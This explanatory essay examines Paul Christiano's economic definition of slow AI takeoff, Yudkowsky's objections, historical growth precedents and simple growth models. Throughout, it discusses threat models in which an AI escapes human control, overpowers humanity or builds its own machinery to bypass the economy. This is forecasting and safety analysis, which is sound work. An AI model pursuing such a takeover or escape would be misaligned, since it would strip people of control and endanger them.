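# Defining slow AI takeoff by economic doublings, and the objection that regulation would keep AI out of GDP

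## Takeoff, world output and the people in the dispute

In discussions of AI, takeoff means the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to a dominant one. People who worry that AI could escape human control have disagreed for years about how long this period will last. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed an economic definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that little sign of dangerous AI would appear in world output before the AI arrived, and several other researchers joined the argument.

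Christiano expects AI to visibly multiply economic growth over several years before any AI is strong enough to take control of the world from humans. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output near its usual path until an AI can bypass the economy. Both expect extreme change and think AI could kill most or all of humanity.

### Takeoff, AGI and foom

A takeoff usually centres on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence commonly means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of that work. When AGI will arrive is a separate question, which researchers call timelines. Someone can think that AGI is thirty years away and the takeoff will then last a week, or that AGI is close and the few years before it will bring growing upheaval.

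People in this debate use "foom" to mean very rapid self-improvement by an AI system. In the typical scenario described in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The world still looks much like today's, and nobody has prepared.

The reasoning behind foom starts from the fact that AI research is itself cognitive work, so an AI that is good enough at it can design a better AI, which can design a better one still. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. A reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions dies out within 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but reaches about 22 million fissions in the ten-thousandth generation if the factor is 1.001. A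 tiny change in the reactor can make that difference, and Yudkowsky thinks a small improvement in an AI's design could matter as much.

Christiano accepts the feedback loop but denies that there is a sudden threshold. He argues that people will already be using AI that is mediocre at improving AI before there is AI that is great at it. In the 2021 conversations he imagined AI doubling the pace of the whole research field, doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year.

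In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing because AI research has no equivalent of neutron decay. Any AI that can steadily improve itself is in some sense past the threshold, but it might still need years for each improvement. That seems right. The chain reaction shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce a jump in its effect, but it gives no evidence about how large the jumps in AI will be.

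### Why the speed matters

The speed of a takeoff affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, Alexander writes, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation turns deadly. Researchers can test systems slightly less capable than people and see how they behave, and governments have time to act. In a fast takeoff, most people still think transformative AI is decades away when it arrives. Methods for controlling it then have to work the first time, because nobody has had a comparable system to practise on.

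Takeoff speed also affects what kind of world AGI arrives in. When Christiano announced his essay, he wrote that he imagined AGI strategies "playing out in a world where everything is already going crazy". He thought other people were imagining the world of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. In Christiano's world, many companies and governments compete over a stream of powerful new technologies, and no single group is in charge of the result. In the other world, much depends on who builds the first AGI and whether they can control it.

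The disagreement affects what people should work on now. People who expect a fast takeoff have reason to put all their effort into alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If takeoff is slow, much of the technical work can wait until there are better systems to study, so people who expect that have more reason to build up the ability to steer governments and companies through the change.

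*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a gradual approach is safer because it leaves time for regulation and for safety experiments on powerful systems. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander cites near the end, worries that the strategic situation keeps shifting in a slow takeoff, so a careful plan may be useless by the time anyone can carry it out. Raemon also worries that fairly stupid AI systems might do fatal damage before clever ones exist.

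Warning also helps little if nobody acts on it. In the same month as his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky predicted that governments would not prepare for AI's effects or coordinate around them, according to the summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published with the conversations. He cited the Covid pandemic, then in its second year, as a crisis that everyone could see but that still had not led governments to take what he thought were the obvious measures.

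The word "slow" can mislead people outside the field, because a takeoff described that way might take only a few years. Alexander's later essay *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's model of roughly the kind of takeoff that people had been calling slow. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

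Christiano made a related point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI changes the world gradually, he argued, it has a large effect before superintelligence exists, and in that sense the effect comes sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present. Christiano takes the date of superintelligence as fixed and asks what happens in the years before it, whereas Yudkowsky counts from 2021.

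### World output and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all finished goods and services a country produces in a year. It includes only these to avoid double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the cost of the flour. World output, or gross world product (GWP), is the same total for the whole world.

The takeoff dispute concerns real output, which removes the effect of inflation, rather than nominal output, which uses each year's own prices. Suppose a country makes only bread, and produces a million loaves at $2.00 one year and a million at $2.10 the next. Its nominal GDP has risen by 5%, but its real GDP has not risen, because it made no more bread than before. If nominal output grows by 5% while prices in general rise by 2%, real output grows by about 3%. If the dispute used nominal output, the economy would appear to double in a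 year when all prices doubled and production stayed the same.

Growth compounds, which is why the debaters can switch between growth rates and doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *T* years it is (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting level. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 3% growth a year, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. The table shows the doubling time for faster growth rates, and how large an economy that starts at 100 would be after four years at each rate.

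| Real growth per year | Doubling time | Output after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 113 |
| 9% | about 8 years | 141 |
| 19% | about 4 years | 201 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 286 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,600 |

Alexander put the doubling time of world output at about 25 years, or growth of just under 3% a year. In the 2021 exchange Christiano gave the current rate as 3 to 4% a year. Doubling in four years therefore requires average growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate, and doubling in one year requires about thirty times the current rate. The growth can be uneven, since four successive years of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% would also double output.

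Christiano described a fast takeoff as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% a year without stopping at 30%. Growth of 3,000% multiplies output by 31 in a year, so output doubles about every ten and a half weeks. Yudkowsky did not recognise his own view in this. He replied that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until the day when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", so people would never live in an economy growing at 3,000%. The two therefore disagreed not only about how sharply growth would accelerate but also about whether the takeoff would appear in output figures at all before everyone died, which Yudkowsky doubted.

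### The participants and the exchanges

Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this debate in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would unfold over decades, as the Industrial Revolution had. Yudkowsky thought it would take somewhere between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one started counting. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, an idea that came to look less relevant as machine learning advanced. According to Alexander, Christiano then took over the case for gradual change, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

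Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has become more alarmed since the debate. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1% (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

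Yudkowsky is a researcher at MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the best-known advocate of the foom scenario. Carl Shulman, who discussed the economic side of the question with him, was in 2021 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Ajeya Cotra was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and had devised a method of forecasting AGI from comparisons with biological brains. Both 2021 affiliations come from *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the online collection of the debates. Cotra now works at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, according to her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

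Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, criticizes any use of GDP to measure takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), he, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Christiano published his essay on his blog on 24 February 2018. Yudkowsky replied more than three years later, on 14 September 2021, typing out his reactions on the chat service Discord as he read through the essay. Christiano joined him that evening for a debate that ran past midnight. Cotra took part in a further conversation on 20 and 21 September. Shulman and Yudkowsky talked on 21 and 22 September, and Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed the discussion from 22 to 24 September.

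MIRI (2021) published the log of the first debate on 22 November and the conversation between Shulman and Yudkowsky on 4 December. In its summaries, MIRI uses "soft" and "hard" takeoff for what Christiano called slow and fast. According to MIRI, Christiano held that systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already contained essentially the technology of AGI, and that steadily adding computing power over the coming decades would make their effects grow predictably. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody found out how, it would probably take the world by surprise.

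The logs, which MIRI left almost unedited, are messages typed quickly by people thinking aloud. The participants revised some of their numbers as they talked. On 21 September, for instance, Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He then raised this to between seven and nine years, and in a later addition to ten.

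## The definition: a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano worded his definition as a prediction. "There will be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles," he wrote, "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles." He added in brackets, "Similarly, we'll see an 8 year doubling before a 2 year doubling, etc."

The word "complete" keeps the prediction from being trivial. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Output has more than doubled over the four years, but only because of the fourth year. Christiano's wording excludes this case, because the four-year period has to end before the one-year doubling starts.

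The definition requires only that the four-year doubling end before the one-year doubling begins. The gap between them may be a day or thirty years, and both may come at any date. The growth may also have any cause. In the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky imagines a group that doubles world output in four years by using a language model on Twitter to persuade voters in a few rich countries to open their borders and permit house-building. He was willing to grant such a case, but still expected everybody to die afterwards.

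The ratio of four between the doubling times determines how abrupt the acceleration can be and still count as slow takeoff. The companion prediction, that an eight-year doubling will come before the first two-year doubling, uses the same ratio at half the speed, but it can come true when the main prediction fails. For example, a decade of 10% annual growth followed by a sudden jump to 100% contains an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, but no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

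### Why Christiano chose output

Christiano defined takeoff by economic output because faster growth is one simple consequence of very powerful AI. He called it "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages", a claim that Kokotajlo and others dispute.

His prediction also relies on his argument that AI good enough to produce about 50% growth in a year will come before AI good enough to produce 100%, probably by a matter of years. Two years at 50% would multiply output by 2.25, which is enough for the four-year doubling. If the gap lasted only one year, output would also have to grow by about 10% in each of the three years before it.

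Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but denied that they would necessarily have much effect. He wrote that an hour before the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He could not think of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value.

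Yudkowsky's examples each concern a single invention around the time it first worked. Christiano answered in the debate that people usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal, then improve it until it becomes one. On this view, the useless prototype comes early, when little depends on it. But the examples do show that 95% of a technology can have almost none of its effect, so Christiano's conclusion requires precursors to be useful and arrive early enough, not just to exist.

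They also have to remain the best available for long enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that the definition is met only if some kind of AI is broad enough to double the world economy in four years and nobody builds a broader one that ends the world in that time. He did not rule this out, but he saw no particular reason to expect it.

### Which growth paths count as slow

Growth that speeds up smoothly usually satisfies the definition. Suppose that output *Y* follows a hyperbolic curve:

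*Y* = *C*(*T* − *t*)^(−*a*)

Here *t* is the date, *C* is a constant, *a* is a positive exponent and *T* is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. No real economy reaches *T*, but the curve is a simple description of an economy that grows faster as it gets bigger.

Write *s* for the number of years left until *T*. Output doubles whenever *s* shrinks by a factor of *r* = 2^(1/*a*). A doubling that takes *n* years and begins with *s* years left ends with *s* − *n* years left, so *s* = *r*(*s* − *n*). Solving for *s* gives the start of the doubling, and subtracting *n* gives its end:

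start: *nr*/(*r* − 1) years before *T*

end: *n*/(*r* − 1) years before *T*

Growth is slower at every earlier date, so this is the first *n*-year interval in which output doubles. Putting in *n* = 4, the four-year doubling ends 4/(*r* − 1) years before *T*. With *n* = 1, the one-year doubling begins *r*/(*r* − 1) years before *T*. The first is over by the time the second begins exactly when

4/(*r* − 1) ≥ *r*/(*r* − 1)

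which means that *r* is at most 4. Since *r* = 2^(1/*a*), the condition is *a* ≥ 1/2.

Each time output doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by *r*, so the next doubling takes 1/*r* as long. A hyperbolic takeoff is therefore slow if the growth rate at most quadruples with each doubling of output. The companion gives the same condition, because only the ratio between the two intervals matters.

| Exponent *a* | Rise in growth rate per doubling of output | Four-year doubling (years before *T*) | One-year doubling begins (years before *T*) | Takeoff |
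|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 times | 12.5 to 8.5 | 3.1 | slow |
| 1 | 2 times | 8 to 4 | 2 | slow |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 5.3 to 1.3 | 1.3 | slow, with nothing to spare |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 4.6 to 0.6 | 1.1 | fast |

The top row roughly matches past growth. In a study for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, and his best fit put *T* at 2047. The curve reaches $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it. Output rises about 61-fold while the time left shrinks tenfold, which makes *a* about 1.8. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimated that the growth rate is proportional to output to the power 0.55, which also makes *a* about 1.8 (1 divided by 0.55). The second estimate adds little evidence, because both cover world output since 10,000 BC and probably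 rely on much the same figures.

If AI merely put the world back on a curve like that, the takeoff would be slow by a wide margin, with the four-year doubling ending more than five years before the one-year doubling began. But the return to the curve may be more abrupt. Roodman found that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than his model predicts from earlier history, and an economy that has fallen behind has to accelerate more sharply to catch up.

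Hyperbolic curves have also failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and extended it until it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The derivation shows what smooth acceleration would look like under Christiano's test, but gives no reason to expect it.

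A sharp break in growth fails the test. If output grows by 3% a year until the year in which it doubles, it has grown by only 13% over the previous four years. Milder breaks can fail too. Growth of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years multiplies output by 1.94, so if output then doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff just counts as fast. If growth in the first year is 9% instead of 5%, output doubles within the four years and the takeoff is slow. People living through these two histories would notice little difference, and Christiano now thinks such borderline cases are quite likely. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, nearly all of it in worlds close to the boundary.

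### Precedents in economic history

Christiano later explained that he had meant his threshold to lie beyond any plausible historical precedent. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked whether it did in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), with Kokotajlo as corresponding author. The group took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, which had taken most of them from the economist Brad DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long and had ended before the later one began.

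The search turned up two apparent exceptions:

- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

AI Impacts was less sure of the second break, because the records are so sparse. It reasoned that output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion towards the end of the previous period, and needed to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that rate, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower earlier. The break roughly coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

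Christiano's test classifies an acceleration like the Industrial Revolution as slow, because output did not double more than four times as fast as it had before. Growth in the nineteenth century did still depart from the earlier pattern. When Open Philanthropy's Roodman fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of what earlier data implied.

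The figures for the ancient world are weak evidence, however. DeLong, whose method Equitable Growth reproduces, multiplied population estimates by estimates of income per person. The income estimates were largely Malthusian, assuming that population growth kept most people close to subsistence. Early output figures therefore depend mostly on population estimates, and nobody counted people at the time. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," and many later researchers use their population figures.

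Other datasets offer little help. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, DeLong's and the Maddison Project's. The Maddison Project continues the work of Angus Maddison, who drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500.

DeLong noted that long-run population estimates mostly agree, which does not make them correct, but that around 5000 BC one author, Blaxter, gives a population about eight times that of the other authorities. This date falls in the middle of the period that matters. DeLong's sources put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC. If the usual estimates had not fallen below that by 5000 BC, Blaxter's figure would be more than 30 million. That is three doublings in 5,000 years, at least one of which must have taken less than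 1,700 years. The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC would then have a suitable predecessor and would no longer be on the list. The earlier break, at the start of farming, would become sharper.

In May 2020, AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind this calculation was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after the last update that September. When Christiano heard of the result, he accepted that he had been wrong about the lack of precedent, but he was sceptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make the two accelerations less sharp.

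There are therefore at most two historical precedents for a break this sharp, both around the spread of farming, when the economy took a thousand years or more to double. That is too few to estimate how often such breaks happen. But someone who expects AI to change the economy as much as farming did cannot dismiss a fast takeoff as unprecedented.

### Cases the wording does not settle

A one-year doubling may never happen. If output doubles in four years and growth then levels off, the natural reading is that the prediction has come true, since no one-year doubling came first. If neither doubling ever happens, AI has not caused a takeoff that shows up in output, and the definition does not apply.

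Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, seem to have struggled with this definition. The site has carried a question on it since March 2018, Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which is scheduled to resolve in 2050. At one point forecasters gave it 57%, while giving 61% to its companion, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), and only 43% to any four-year doubling before 2050. If the first question resolves in 2050 and a yes requires a four-year doubling by then, its probability cannot be higher than that 43%. The gap may exist because the three questions drew different numbers of forecasters. Some people may also have answered the first question on the assumption that a one-year doubling will happen.

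Recovery from a slump could also be mistaken for a takeoff. If a disaster halved world output and the economy recovered within a year, output would double in a year without any new technology. A recovery over four years would look like a "slow takeoff". AI Impacts found a mild example. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, partly because it had fallen between 1100 and 1300. The case stayed off the list only because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

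When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a bet in 2021 on 10% growth in world output within a year, Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, and Christiano agreed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) avoids this problem by comparing each year's output with the highest level in any earlier year. It calls growth explosive when output exceeds that peak by 30%. Christiano's definition could likewise count a doubling only if output reaches twice its previous peak.

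Humanity may also die before either doubling is complete. During the debate, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Christiano's prediction if things began to feel crazy in AI in 2025 and the world ended less than four years later, well before the economy had doubled. Christiano replied that his prediction would be wrong if 2025 brought a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy. If things merely felt crazy four years before the Dyson sphere, he said, he and Yudkowsky would have to be careful about what "crazy" meant. One meaning he suggested was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep even that from adding much to GDP.

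Yudkowsky rejected the idea of growth leaping from 3% to 3,000% because it assumes that the economy survives the acceleration and that someone is left to measure it. He expected the economy to keep pushing output back to its usual path until an AI builds its own molecular machinery and no longer depends on the economy.

Yudkowsky could still apply the definition to his own view if an AI that consumes and transforms the solar system within a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. On that condition, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. Without it, his scenario has no one-year doubling, so strictly the takeoff is neither slow nor fast under the definition. The condition goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of output. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, for instance, counts only what statistical agencies measure, and those agencies would no longer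 exist in his scenario. But the condition seems fair here, because Christiano wanted to know whether the world would get years of visible acceleration first, and in Yudkowsky's scenario it clearly does not.

### The word "slow"

A slow takeoff in this sense would be faster than any recorded growth of the world economy. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and Open Philanthropy's Roodman notes that even this pace would have been unthinkable in the Middle Ages. The highest annual growth rate Christiano mentioned in the 2021 debate was 5.5%, for 2006–2007. To double in four years, output would have to grow at more than three times that rate throughout.

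Earlier usage was different. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which AI Impacts cites for the common meaning, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Raemon complained about the term in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon used to think "slow takeoff" meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time, and thought Christiano's views had encouraged the confusion, since Christiano expected takeoff to be both smooth and late. In a smooth takeoff, AI starts helping with AI research early, so Raemon weakly expects superintelligence to arrive sooner than in a sharp takeoff, where developers do not seriously apply AI to their own work until near the end.

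Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude they had plenty of time. The suggested replacements were "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Tom Davidson also considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer, and *Davidson on takeoff speeds* illustrates the point with Mount Everest. Its face is continuous, with no point much higher than the point a millimetre away, but it is still very steep.

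"Smooth" is not an exact replacement, though, because a hyperbolic curve with an exponent of 1/3 has no jumps and still counts as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the related objection that AI could improve steadily while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it became transformative. Christiano answered with a simple model that adds AI output to human output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows.

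## How fast AI output can grow before a takeoff counts as fast

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. AI's part grows much faster, but it starts so small that total output barely changes until AI's part has nearly caught up. The author accepts that a takeoff could go differently, but found it hard to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in GDP well before it becomes superintelligent.

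Even if regulation leaves every business free to use AI wherever it is profitable, economic output may double in one year before it has completed a four-year doubling.

Christiano answered that he did not understand the difficulty. He thought it extremely easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars of value well before superintelligence, and said one could arrive at such a scenario by listing possible applications or by extending current growth for five to ten years. He also offered a model of how fast AI output can grow before a takeoff counts as fast.

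### The additive model

Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is simply AI output plus human output. Fix human output at 1, call AI output *A*, and let *A* grow by a constant factor *g* each year. Total output is 1 + *A* now and 1 + *gA* a year from now. It doubles within the year when

1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*)

which gives *A* = 1/(*g* − 2). Before *A* reaches that level, total output grows by less than 100% a year, so this is where the first one-year doubling begins.

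For the takeoff to count as slow, total output at that moment must be at least twice what it was four years earlier, when AI output was smaller by a factor of *g*⁴:

1 + *A* ≥ 2(1 + *A*/*g*⁴)

Substituting *A* = 1/(*g* − 2) and simplifying leaves

*g* ≤ 3 − 2/*g*⁴

The last term is tiny, so the threshold is about 2.97. AI output that roughly triples each year is on the boundary, and anything faster counts as a fast takeoff.

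The case *g* = 3 shows why. The one-year doubling begins when AI and people each produce 1 unit of output, because AI output then rises from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, and the total from about 1 to 2. If AI output grows faster, it can double the economy in a year while still smaller than human output, so it will have added less beforehand.

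Human output would not actually stay constant. If it grows by 3% a year, the same calculation moves the threshold to about 3.2, so tripling counts as slow.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of total output over the previous four years, human output fixed | The same, with human output growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
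| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85 times | 3.13 times |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98 times | 2.19 times |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33 times | 1.49 times |

(The second column is for fixed human output. It changes by only 3% in the other case.)

If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the takeoff comfortably counts as slow, but the four-year doubling finishes only about eight months before the one-year doubling begins. At a factor of 5, AI is a quarter of the economy when the one-year doubling begins, and the world economy has grown by an average of about 7 to 10% a year over the previous four years.

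If AI output doubles each year in this model, GDP never doubles within a single year. Human output does not double, so the total always grows by less than 100%. This rules out the scenario described in a follow-up comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, in which AI's value doubles annually and carries GDP from $100 trillion to $200 trillion during 2033. GDP does still double within four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

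Christiano's companion prediction, an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, is much harder to meet here. AI output grows by *g*² in two years, so *g*² replaces *g* in the condition, and the threshold for *g* falls to about 1.7, or 1.9 with 3% human growth. If AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the main prediction comes true and the companion fails. On the hyperbolic curves of the previous section, either both predictions came true or both failed. The results can differ here because AI output grows at a constant rate from a small base, so the curve of total output bends more sharply at first than later.

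### What slows the takeoff

Christiano thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year when he wrote, which implies a fast takeoff under the bare model. He gave several reasons to expect a slower one.

The main one is complementarity. People and AI systems are good at different things, so together they produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. Christiano called this effect "obviously massive" today, and thought that even a modest amount of it would slow the takeoff significantly. A small change to the model supports him. Let total output be

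*Y* = 1 + *A* + 2√*A*

where the last term is the extra that people and AI produce by working together. The threshold then rises from about 3 to about 5.6. At *g* = 5, total output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, instead of growing by a third. The particular formula is arbitrary, but the direction is general. Working alongside people lets AI raise output while its own contribution is still small, and this moves growth to earlier years.

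One source of complementarity is horizon length, roughly the length of task an AI can complete on its own. If an AI does excellent work for an hour but is unreliable over a month, people have to run its projects. Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff.

A commenter replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore in practice, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only some of the steps in a job. If AI does a share *p* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. The thought is presumably that people hold the AI back while they remain involved, so the big gains come only with full automation. But partial automation still brings a gain under this law, though a limited one. If AI does half of the work in every job and people spend the time they save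 on more of the same work, output doubles, which is all the four-year test requires. The commenter did agree that slow takeoff would be likely if complementarity turned out to matter.

Christiano's other reasons concern the growth of AI itself. Better AI supplies more research labour, but AI progress also takes computers and large experimental training runs, which accumulate more slowly, so doubling the labour does not double the research. Researchers also get in each other's way, so twice as many do not finish the same work in half the time. Part of AI's recent growth came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to multiply once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Each of these raises the pace of AI progress that a fast takeoff requires, though he did not think any one of them would make the takeoff slow.

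### What speeds it up

Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour goes back into improving AI, progress would start to accelerate when AI does the work of millions of people, long before it does the work of billions. At that point AI might still produce only a thousandth as much as people do. If its output then grew tenfold each year, world output would begin its one-year doubling after a little over two years, when AI output reached an eighth of human output. By then AI would have added about 12% to world output, on top of any growth in human output.

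Any such acceleration makes a takeoff less likely to count as slow, for two reasons. It pushes *g* above the threshold in the final years, and slower growth earlier means that more of AI's output was already in the total four years before. If AI output grows by half each year for four years until it equals human output, and then triples in a year, total output has grown by a factor of only 1.67 in the four years before the explosive year.

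Christiano expected the value of extra AI to accelerate too. When he wrote, adding more AI systems brought very small economic returns, but he thought those returns would eventually be at least as large as those from adding people. If AI's quantity grows smoothly while each unit becomes more valuable, its output grows faster than its quantity.

Christiano thought that whether a takeoff counts as fast might depend on how AI research is valued. High pay for AI researchers would raise the measured value of AI systems that do the same work, perhaps by a factor of 10 or even 100 compared with ordinary labour, so some of the growth would appear earlier. He doubted that the economy would adjust fast enough for AI companies to receive a large share of GDP before AI transformed it. He thought it fairly likely that some ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. He thought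 it fair to read his prediction as counting human cognitive work as equally valuable in every field. The reading most favourable to him used the valuation that "alien accountants" would give if they worked out the present value of everything on Earth, including research that had not yet produced returns. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by that measure.

That last reading concedes too much. National accounts count spending on data centres and research as investment, but not a rise in an AI company's market value, however well founded. If only alien accountants would call a takeoff slow, then ordinary output gave little sign of it, even though output was supposed to be something people could watch.

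Christiano also said that knowing how much revenue AI reaches before it becomes transformative would settle much of the question. At the time, he guessed that AI revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing by a factor of two to four a year. He thought a slow takeoff was very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions before AI became transformative. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the result depends on how one values speculative investment in AI.

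### The argument from time

The model assumes that AI output keeps compounding until it rivals human output. If AI output triples every year, it takes about nine years to grow from $5 billion to $100 trillion. If superintelligence comes sooner, it will arrive before AI output is large enough to produce the four-year doubling.

After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that recent progress had made a fast takeoff on Christiano's definition look more likely, because it had made timelines look shorter. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. A slow takeoff therefore requires weaker systems to spread through the economy and double world output before then, and they do not have enough time if superintelligence is only a few years off.

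The table shows how fast world output would have to grow after the end of 2026 for a four-year doubling to finish in time, assuming it grew by 3% a year until then.

| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed before then |
|---|---|
| start of 2028 | 83% in 2027 |
| start of 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| start of 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| start of 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

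The AI Futures Project's forecasts fall near the top of this table. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. They relied most on METR's estimate that progress at the AI developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

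Christiano's confidence in a slow takeoff depended on when he expected transformative AI to arrive. In his comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he suggested that people mainly struggle to imagine a slow takeoff if they have trouble picturing transformative AI arriving in the 2030s instead of the 2020s. He then considered the 2030s the most likely period. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He was not forecasting output, but someone who moves that much probability to the next year, and still expects superintelligence to transform the economy quickly, should also raise their chance of a fast takeoff.

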